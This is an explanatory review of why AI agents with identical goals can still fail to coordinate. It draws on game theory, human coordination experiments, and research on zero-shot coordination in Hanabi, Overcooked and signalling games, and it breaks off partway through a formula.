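# Miscoordination among AI agents that share a goal

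## What miscoordination is and why shared goals do not prevent it

Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same outcome but choose actions that don't fit together. When a phone call drops, for example, both people usually want to resume it. If both call back at once, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, no call comes. Economists and philosophers have studied such failures among people since about 1960. The failures now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because developers have begun to run groups of AI agents, which are programs that take actions on their own to complete a task. These agents can have exactly the same goal and still get in each other's way. Whether they will stop doing so as they become more capable is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on why a shared goal is not enough.

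### The definition, and its neighbours

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of AI groups by what the agents want and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. One example of conflict is a simulation in which language models draw on a common resource such as a fishing lake. Each model gains by taking more, and even the most advanced models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. For example, after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, drivers paid more and margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28%.

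Under this definition, agents have the same goal only if they rank every outcome identically, like members of a team that wins or loses together. Game theorists call this a common-interest game. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals, not the same goal. When agents agree on the ranking, there is a best joint result, and Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by how far the agents fall short of it.

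People rarely meet this standard, since even teammates may each want to score the winning goal, but software meets it easily. The most likely case is when one person or firm sets several agents to work on a single job. The report also includes cases where the goals almost match, such as two self-driving cars on the same road, where a collision would do far more harm than either car could gain by getting ahead.

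Hammond and colleagues describe three ways miscoordination arises. Agents may have incompatible strategies, each of which works well with a partner that uses the same one. They may also struggle with credit assignment. When several agents learn at once, each sees the joint result but cannot easily tell whose action produced it, so it may learn the wrong lesson. Finally, their interactions may be too limited, with no shared history to learn from and no time or means to exchange messages.

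They think it is reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, though it may still cause harm in the near term. They do not extend this optimism to conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals conflict with the outcome people want and greater skill may make matters worse. This is a forecast rather than a measured trend. The one miscoordination experiment they ran themselves shows how bad the problem can get when nobody has arranged a common rule.

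### Two drivers and an ambulance

In the experiment, two simulated cars were on a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind them. A separate copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, controlled each car. The experimenters had fine-tuned one copy (trained it further on a small set of examples) on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people checked them. During a run, a model that can read images described the scene in words, and each driver model chose one action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if the two actions together blocked the ambulance.

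The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, or 77.5%. Unspecialised GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40.

With a gap that wide, the small number of runs matters less than the experiment's other limits. The experimenters trained the clash in on purpose, so the result does not show how often agents in real use have opposed habits. The models are several generations old. Hammond and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out the complex sensors and continuous control of real driving. The unspecialised drivers came from the same model and presumably had the same defaults, which may partly explain their low failure rate. The experiment does establish that training each agent to be correct by its own local standard can make the pair perform much worse, even when both follow the rules they learned and neither aims to block the ambulance.

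### Why the goal does not settle the choice

In the simplest version of the problem, two drivers are heading toward each other and each must choose a side of the road. Each driver scores 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they crash. In each cell below, the first number is driver A's score and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

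An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. The payoffs in the table are the same for each. A driver who knows all the payoffs, reasons without error and wants only a safe passage still has no basis for choosing a side without some idea of what the other driver will do.

In games of pure opposition, such as two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. Common-interest games offer no such guarantee, because how well a strategy does depends on the partner.

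Two strangers who pick at random from *n* equally good conventions match with probability *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*. They fail with probability 1 − 1/*n*, which is one half for the two sides of the road and nine tenths for ten possible meeting places. Agents can also do worse than random choice. If one agent picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ* and the other picks it with probability *qᵢ*, the probability of a match is the sum of the products *pᵢqᵢ*. If both agents have the same leaning, the sum rises above 1/*n*. If they lean in opposite directions, it drops towards zero as each follows its leaning more consistently. That is roughly what happened to the GPT-3.5 drivers. Two cars tossing coins for a side would have blocked the ambulance about half the time, and the trained pair blocked it more often.

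People mostly coordinate better than they would by choosing at random. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are options that people choose without discussion because they stand out to everyone. Schelling wrote that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key" (quoted in *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*). When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York with no place agreed, they favoured Grand Central Station. Each person only had to expect the other to think of the station, even if it wasn't the best place to meet.

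In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used the same idea to explain how such choices last. On Lewis's account, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do, although a different regularity would also have worked. Precedent largely sustains it, because what people did last time stands out this time. A convention therefore depends on expectations, and a newcomer can share the group's goal without having any of those expectations.

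In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for principles by which rational players could single out one equilibrium from the structure of the game alone, without relying on history. The principle they ranked highest was payoff dominance, which tells players to choose an equilibrium if it is better for everybody than all the others. Ordinary game theory does not imply this principle, even though it seems obvious. The better option is worth choosing only if the partner will choose it, and the partner is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular. Payoff dominance also does not help drivers choose between left and right, because both equilibria have the same payoffs.

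### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments with people provide evidence about both parts of this theory, which cover choosing among equally good options and choosing an option that everyone agrees is best.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, turned Schelling's informal questions into a controlled experiment. They asked some people to pick any answer to questions such as "name a flower" and rewarded others for giving the same answer as an unseen partner. Answers were much more alike among those trying to match, so those people were doing more than reporting their own tastes.

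*Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2017) reports an experiment with the same kind of task, in which 100 students at the University of East Anglia in England each played 16 matching games with an anonymous partner. In half the games the students chose from five listed options, and in the other half they could write anything that fitted the category. The researchers used the answers to calculate the probability that two randomly drawn students would match.

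| Category | Match probability, open choice | Match probability, five options |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Fast food chains | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Cities | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Metals | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Positive numbers | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Random choice among five options would give a matching rate of 0.20, and the students matched more often than that in every category. With open choice, which gave them more options, they matched significantly more often in six of the 16 categories and less often only for metals. This is the reverse of what 1 − 1/*n* would suggest. People look for whatever stands out instead of choosing at random, and an open question can make that easier to find.

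These successes depend on who is asked and how the question is put, though. The students' most common supermarket was Tesco and their most common sport was football, but a group in another country might well answer differently. When students could name any city, the most common answer was London, but when they chose from a list of five that included London, it was Norwich. A student who saw the list and a student who saw the open question would therefore have had different focal points, even though they came from the same campus and both wanted to match.

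In the other classic experiment, the players could easily see which outcome was best. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes how students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking. Each player earned $0.60 plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times the player's own effort (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Everyone got $1.30 if they all chose 7 and $0.70 if they all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10.

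Each of the seven effort levels is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. The players' first choices varied widely. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had dropped to effort 1.

Variations on the game show that confusion did not cause the collapse. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84% of players chose 7 immediately and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, the same players' effort collapsed again, with 84% reaching effort 1 within five rounds. Group size also mattered. In fixed pairs, 90% of players reached effort 7 within seven rounds.

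A short calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose each of the other 15 players in a group of 16 chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then has a higher expected payoff than the safe $0.70 only if the chance that all 15 choose 7 is above one half. If they choose independently, each must choose 7 with a probability above 0.955. With a single partner, that probability only has to be above 0.5.

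This game is not quite a case of miscoordination in the strict sense, because players who choose different efforts earn different payoffs. If one player chooses 1 and another chooses 7, the first gets $0.70 and the second gets $0.10. Only in the version where effort had no cost did all players always earn the same, and there they succeeded almost completely. But that version was also unusually easy, because a player could never lose by choosing 7, so the result does not show that identical payoffs are enough to prevent miscoordination.

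A fairer test keeps the cost of effort but gives all 16 players the same goal, the group's total earnings. If the other 15 all choose 7, a player who drops to 1 now costs the group $18.60, while a wasted effort of 7 costs it $0.60. Effort 7 is therefore the better choice if the chance that all the others choose it is above 1 in 32, which means a probability of about 0.79 for each if they choose independently. The common goal makes the good outcome much easier to reach but does not guarantee it, because players who doubt one another enough will still choose 1 for the group's sake.

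In a related experiment by the same researchers, groups of nine played a game in which each player did best by staying close to the group's median effort, and higher medians paid more. Crawford reports that nearly every group converged completely within ten rounds on its first-round median. The players coordinated, but often on an equilibrium that was worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

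### Talk as a cure

None of these players could speak to each other. If they could, much of the difficulty ought to disappear, for reasons Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk*. Cheap talk means messages that do not directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the railway station. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. Roberto can believe her for two reasons: she would want him to believe it only if it were true, and once she thinks he believes it, going there is her own best choice. Her message therefore gets them both to a good restaurant. Relying on a focal point could instead lead them to the restaurant by the station, if that is the one that stands out.

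Hammond and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, arguing that one agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because when their goals are identical the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in the 1970s that a shared signal can replace a message. If all players see the same random event, or related parts of it, they can base their actions on it. When nobody gains by ignoring the signal, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Crawford considers two drivers at a crossing who succeed only if one goes and the other stops. If nothing distinguishes their roles, the stable pattern is for half of all drivers to go and half to stop, and half the meetings fail. A shared signal such as a traffic light, green for one driver and red for the other, lets them succeed every time.

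Both cures work only under certain conditions. The message has to arrive before the parties act, which may not be possible for an ambulance on the road. Someone also has to speak first, or both parties may announce different plans and have to start again, like two people dodging the same way on a pavement. In a game of pure coordination, this delay is harmless if there is time for more talk. Aumann later raised a further objection, which applies when interests are only partly aligned but not when payoffs are identical. A hunter who means to chase rabbits may still gain if a partner believes they are going after a stag together, so a promise to hunt stag proves little. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would help even then.

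More fundamentally, communication assumes a common language. Farrell and Rabin point out that rational listeners could treat every message as noise, and that speakers who expected this might as well babble. People avoid this because they start from the usual meanings of words. These meanings are themselves conventions, and explaining them was one of Lewis's main purposes. Signals are conventions too. In Crawford's crossing example, "stop on green, go on red" would work just as well if everyone followed it. People who talk to solve a new coordination problem therefore rely on having already solved an earlier one, which is what their words and signals mean.

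Language models have learned human languages, so they start with much of that older problem solved, which is the best argument for the optimistic forecast. The remaining problem is narrower. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents must also recognise when there is something to coordinate and what it is, and must connect words to actions in the same way even if their tools differ. An agent that does not suspect its partner is using a different convention has no reason to mention it. Language-model agents still fail to coordinate even when they have an open channel, so being able to talk is not enough.

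### Research directions and basic terms

Hammond and colleagues recommend research on communication protocols, on norms and conventions for settings where agents can't communicate or communication isn't enough, and on agents' ability to model one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an earlier agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, covers cooperation more widely, including cases where interests differ. It groups the abilities that agents need under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

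Much of this work uses terms from machine learning. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action from what it has seen. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with partners from its own training. Cross-play means testing it with partners trained separately. Zero-shot coordination means acting well with a new partner at the first meeting, with no prior agreement or joint training.

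On the two-sided road, a policy of always keeping left earns a perfect score in self-play, where it is paired with a copy of itself, and so does a policy of always keeping right. In cross-play, where the two are paired with each other, they crash every time. A developer who looked only at the self-play scores would miss the problem. Separately trained game-playing agents have failed in the same way.

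## Experiments that pair separately trained agents

To test whether agents can work with partners they didn't train with, researchers train several teams by the same method on the same game and then mix the teams. Between training runs they usually change only the random seed, a number that determines a neural network's starting values and the random events during training. With ten runs, they can fill a ten-by-ten table by pairing the first player from each run with the second player from each run. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, from agents trained together, and the other 90 cells hold the cross-play scores. If the cross-play average is much lower than the self-play average, the teams have learned habits that work only among their own members.

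### The lever game

*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no names or positions that both players see in the same way, so none can serve as a focal point, and the strangers match one time in ten.

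Now suppose one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. Players who aim for the full point must still choose among nine identical levers, so they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is unique, so both players can find it without labels, and if both pull it they score 0.9 every time.

In the lever game, two agents each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the other pays 0.9. Separately trained agents could coordinate on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out. Two agents that train together will never settle on it, because they can agree on a 1-point lever during training and score slightly more. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 seeds, the self-play agents earned the full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Harsanyi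 and Selten's payoff dominance principle would not have helped, because it rules out the 0.9 lever and cannot choose among the other nine.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues designed other-play, a training method that leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever. It relies on a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its situations and actions without changing the rules or rewards. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1-point lever with the 0.9 lever is not, because that changes the rewards.

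J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when the first agent follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play searches for the pair with the highest average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the game's symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy relabelled by φ. If both agents have learned to pull lever 4, they score 1 in self-play. Under other-play they average only 1/9, because the relabelling is equally likely to turn the partner's lever 4 into any of the nine equal levers. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so agents that both pull it still score 0.9. In practice, the program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled version of each practice game and trains the agents with an ordinary learning method, so the designer does not have to calculate the average.

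The argument for other-play assumes that two firms are each building an agent and can agree on a training method, but have no common labels for the game, so each firm's agent is equally likely to come out in any of the relabelled forms. Relabelling both agents in the same way changes nothing, so only the difference between their labels matters, and other-play maximises the average score over that difference. If one firm uses other-play, the other therefore cannot do better with a different method, and no method that both could share would give them a higher score. The argument fails if the firms have common labels, because they could then use a focal point to earn the full point.

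### Hanabi and its private codes

Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. The highest possible score is 25.

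Describing 25 cards one at a time by colour and by rank would take 50 hints, but Bard and colleagues calculate that even two players can give at most 29. People make up the difference by working out why a partner gave a hint. If a partner chooses to point out a single red card, that card is probably safe to play now, and even beginners draw that conclusion in their first game.

Teams of learning agents also pack extra meaning into hints, but that meaning can be arbitrary. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Such codes can be very efficient. Bard and colleagues tested a hand-written program that uses modular arithmetic to encode information for every player in a single hint. It averaged 24.89 with five players, compared with 20.25 for a program without this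 arithmetic. Training that rewards only the team's own score therefore pushes agents towards codes, whether or not a stranger could guess them. Bard and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning methods by mixing agents from separate training runs. In the two-player game, agents trained with the stronger method reached 22.73 with their own partners, but mixed teams scored barely above zero.

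Hu and colleagues then tried other-play on two-player Hanabi. They used colour as the symmetry, since swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game unchanged. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best learning method for the game, and trained 12 agents per variant, with three seeds for each of four network designs. In some variants, the agents also learned an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

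| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, but the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. In one SAD team, a player hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play removes codes like this, which depend on treating the colours differently, but not codes that treat all colours alike. For example, one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

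Network design also affected how well the agents cooperated. With other-play alone, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs. Cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated and found a wider range of strategies.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, in alternating order and without being told anything about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The averages include the points from those games, which the official rules would score as zero. One person played each deck with the other-play agent and another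 played it with the self-play agent. Scores were higher with the other-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and equal on two.

Each agent played only twenty games, but the difference is too large to be due to luck. The self-play agent was also a better partner than the first row of the table suggests. It averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but people scored less than half of that with it.

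### Where other-play falls short

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues assumed the designer would supply. Swapping colours is an obvious symmetry in Hanabi, but many tasks have none that are obvious. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), Darius Muglich and colleagues showed that agents can learn usable relabellings from play alone. They looked for relabellings that preserve a policy's average score, a looser requirement than leaving every rule of the game unchanged. Agents trained with other-play coordinated significantly better with this larger set. The search covers only one-to-one relabellings, and its success depends heavily on which policies the researchers learn them from.

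Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The proof that both designers should use other-play relies on an unstated assumption that the method has only one best solution, but it can have several. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. The players gain a point each time they match and lose one each time they don't, and after the first round each sees which lever the other pulled. They can only guess in the first round, but if they match, they can coordinate in the second by both repeating their choice or both switching levers. Either rule earns 0.5 points on average, and other-play rates them equally. If one player uses the repeat rule and the other uses the switch rule, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average drops to −0.5.

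Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw, rather than imperfect training, may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play that remained when Hu and colleagues used other-play without the auxiliary task. As a fix, they propose that each designer train many candidates, score them with a tie-breaking function that all designers share, and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, but argue that sharing an arbitrary function is much like agreeing in advance to keep left, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such agreements. They would let designers share general ideas about training but no code, settings or seeds, and they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

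### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same researchers, takes a different approach. It aims to stop agents from reading private meanings into each other's actions. An agent learns to act as if every past action had been random, while expecting its partner to act sensibly from now on.

If a partner who hints at random points out a green card, the agent learns only that the card is green, so the agents cannot develop an arbitrary code from such hints. The agent still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to act well on true information. The researchers prove that the method has a single solution for any given starting assumption about past behaviour, so in theory separate runs end up with the same policy and cross-play scores equal self-play scores.

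A small game shows the difference between self-play and off-belief learning. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light, but about half the runs settle on "on means cat" and half on "on means dog", so pairs from different runs score either +10 or −10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 with every partner.

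The method can also restore some conventions, one level at a time. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, a level 3 agent as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. In two-player Hanabi, level 1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. That is about three points below the best teams that use codes, a rough measure of how much agents lose by playing without conventions. Level 4 agents recovered most of those points, scoring 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, without a large gap between the two.

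Off-belief learning, as stated, works only when players take turns. If they move at the same time, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method becomes ordinary self-play and fails in the lever game. Designers can impose an artificial order of play, but the order they choose may change the result. People also adapt to each other and form new conventions during a game, as two players do when they repeat a lever that worked. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning does not capture this and call for fundamentally new methods.

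### One standard setting

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that much of the difficulty in training compatible Hanabi agents with ordinary methods came from a single setting, the entropy bonus. Researchers had assumed for several years that ordinary methods could not produce such agents. Entropy measures how random an agent's choices are, and many training methods add a small reward for it so that the agent keeps trying different actions. Forkel's team raised this bonus well above its usual level. After training, they removed the randomness by making each agent always take its most probable action.

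In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a low bonus of 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus of 0.05, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, slightly above the previous cross-play record of 24.30, held by a variant of off-belief learning. With five players, teams trained with the low bonus averaged 24.09 in self-play but only 0.32 in cross-play. A bonus of 0.08 raised the five-player cross-play score to 21.27, and to 23.59 with a different network design.

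A rough explanation is that a private code helps little while the partner still often acts at random. Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, whatever its starting point, and that this policy treats symmetrical options alike. The proof covers idealised learning that follows the exact direction of improvement. An earlier version also covered learning from noisy samples, which is how real training works, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and withdrew it.

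The method fails when good coordination requires trust in the partner. In a version of the pet game where showing Bob the pet carries an 8-point penalty, the best label-free plan is still to show it, for a net gain of 2 points. But with a bonus high enough to prevent private codes, Alice cannot count on Bob to guess correctly after she takes the penalty, so she learns to end the game for 1 point. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game that researchers proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could not learn to play well.

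These results bear on whether more capable agents will stop miscoordinating. In Hanabi the gap nearly vanished while self-play skill did not change, so the improvement came from a change in what training rewarded. Memory did help, as networks that remembered earlier turns became compatible at a much lower bonus than networks that saw only the latest turn. Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents without memory have to convey everything through specialised signals. But more complicated networks did worse with other-play, which suggests that added capacity can either help or hurt.

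### Codes that only their makers understand

A message channel doesn't solve all this by itself, because agents that start without a language have to invent one. Researchers study this with a game in which a sender sees one of several meanings and sends a signal, and a receiver has to guess the meaning. If signals carry no penalty, every code that gives each meaning its own signal works equally well. With five meanings and five signals, there are 120 such codes. Each team settles on one by chance during training, and a receiver from another team has no way to tell which.

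Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, looked for features of the physical world that could make one code better than the rest. They used the facts that some meanings come up more often than others and that some signals, such as large gestures, take more energy. The code that uses the least energy overall gives the lowest-energy signal to the most common meaning, the next lowest to the next most common, and so on. Separate teams could in principle all arrive at this code.

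In a simple test with five meanings and ten signals, agents understood their own partners 97% of the time, whether or not they were penalised for using energy. Agents trained separately understood each other 15% of the time without the penalty and 58% with it, though results varied widely between pairs. A receiver that ignored the signal and always guessed the most common meaning would have been right 44% of the time. The task was harder with simulated robot arms that signalled by moving. With ten meanings, an outside observer that had watched other arms' movements was right about new ones 30% of the time, below the 34% it could have achieved by guessing. It reached 61% when the experimenters gave it the energy of each movement directly, so the movements had a common structure that the observer had not found on its own.

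In a follow-up study, *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made the simple test harder by giving several signals the same cost. Self-play agents then scored 0.95 with the partners they had trained with and 0.24 with agents trained separately. The second score was below the 0.44 for ignoring the message because each receiver confidently applied the wrong code.

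Their remedy is to train several teams, look for relabellings that turn one team's code into another's, and treat those relabellings as symmetries. They then train new teams with other-play and repeat the process until strangers do as well as partners. Strangers scored 0.93, the same as partners and as agents trained by other-play with the correct symmetries supplied. The agents needed both a penalty on signals and unequally common meanings to arrive at the same code. The score fell to 0.27 without the penalty, and to 0.20, which is chance, when all meanings were equally common.

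### How far the results carry

Cross-play experiments isolate the cause of failure unusually well. The agents have the same reward, the same training method and similar skill, and in the strictest version they differ only by chance. A large drop in score when they change partners must therefore come from incompatible habits.

Different designers would each write their own code, so their agents would differ in more than the random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, with different network designs and training settings, and training each with eight seeds. They dropped the 11 versions that played poorly even with their own partners. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 with unfamiliar partners from the same version and 4.85 with those from other versions, not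 a meaningful difference. The result covers one game and one method, and a single research team wrote all the versions.

Partners trained by a different method are a much harder test. In the off-belief study, Hu and colleagues also paired their Hanabi agents with three others. One was trained with other-play and used rank hints to tell its partner to play a card. Another had learned to favour colour hints, and the third imitated human games from an online site.

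| Agent | Same method, other runs | Rank-hint agent | Colour-hint agent | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Off-belief agents handled a wider range of partners, but even at level 4 they lost seven points with the human imitator and nine with the rank-hint agent. A near-perfect cross-play score shows that agents trained with the same method are compatible with each other, but it is much weaker evidence that they are compatible with other partners.

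In all these tests except the board game trial, the partners were programs. The games were small and had fixed rules, and the agents had practised them extensively. Bard and colleagues tested one method that trained for 20 billion turns of Hanabi. Agents doing real work, however, will often meet an unfamiliar partner and an unfamiliar task at the same time.

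## Experiments with people and unfamiliar teammates

People are slower than trained agents, make more mistakes, and change what they are doing when it isn't working. An agent that works well with other programs may therefore be a poor partner for a person. Much of the evidence comes from a cooking game.

### The kitchen test

In Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two players share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players the same 20 points, and both can see the whole kitchen.

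Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the game with five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook nearer to different equipment, so they do best by dividing the work.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise.
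- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, and neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards cooks who pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in small groups that learned together. They also recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict each person's next action and produces a rough imitation of a human player. They made two clones from separate halves of the recordings. One served as a training partner for a third kind of agent, and the other stood in for a person in the tests.

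The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated person. The agents trained with a clone did far better with the simulated person, although the test used a different clone. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent outscored both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. The researchers excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

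### Why expecting a perfect partner backfires

Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why self-play agents can beat people at games like Go but still be poor partners for them. In a competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a game with a shared goal, an agent that expects perfect play from its partner chooses the move that leads to 8 points, but both get 1, the worst result available, if the partner makes a mistake.

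The same thing happens in the kitchen. Suppose a person is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent is beside a pot that still needs an onion. The most efficient plan is for the person to turn back for an onion and for the agent to serve the soup, but the person reaches for a dish instead. An agent that expects the person to play perfectly keeps heading for its own dish, and nobody fetches the onion.

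Carroll and colleagues tested this directly with a planning program that calculated a nearly optimal plan for both cooks and recalculated it after every step. It still did badly with the simulated person, largely because it planned for a partner who moved faster than people do. When the researchers gave it an exact model of the simulated person, its score improved.

Self-play agents had a related problem because they acted as if their partners shared their habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the agents' scores differed less with real people than with a clone that could not adapt.

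### Training with a varied pool

Recording people is expensive, so other researchers have tried to get the same benefit from a varied pool of simulated partners.

The simplest method is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds and saved a copy of each at the start of training, at the point where it earned half its final score, and at the end. The pool therefore varies in conventions, because of the different seeds, and in skill, because of the earlier copies. They then trained a new agent to maximise its average score with all 96 partners. The partners are frozen during this training, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

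Including weak partners in the training pool mattered most. When paired with a model that imitates human players, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game after training with the full pool, but only 4.7 after training with just the fully trained copies. Adding partners with different network designs to the full pool didn't help.

Strouse and colleagues also ran a trial in which 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a clone of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. It used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that "some of my partners seemed to know they needed to move around me".

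Different seeds do not guarantee different behaviour, so two other methods reward variety directly. Trajectory Diversity, or TrajeDi, comes from Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*. It trains the pool π₁, …, πₙ and the final agent *b* together to maximise

Σᵢ [J(b, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + J(b, b) + α·D(π₁, …, πₙ),

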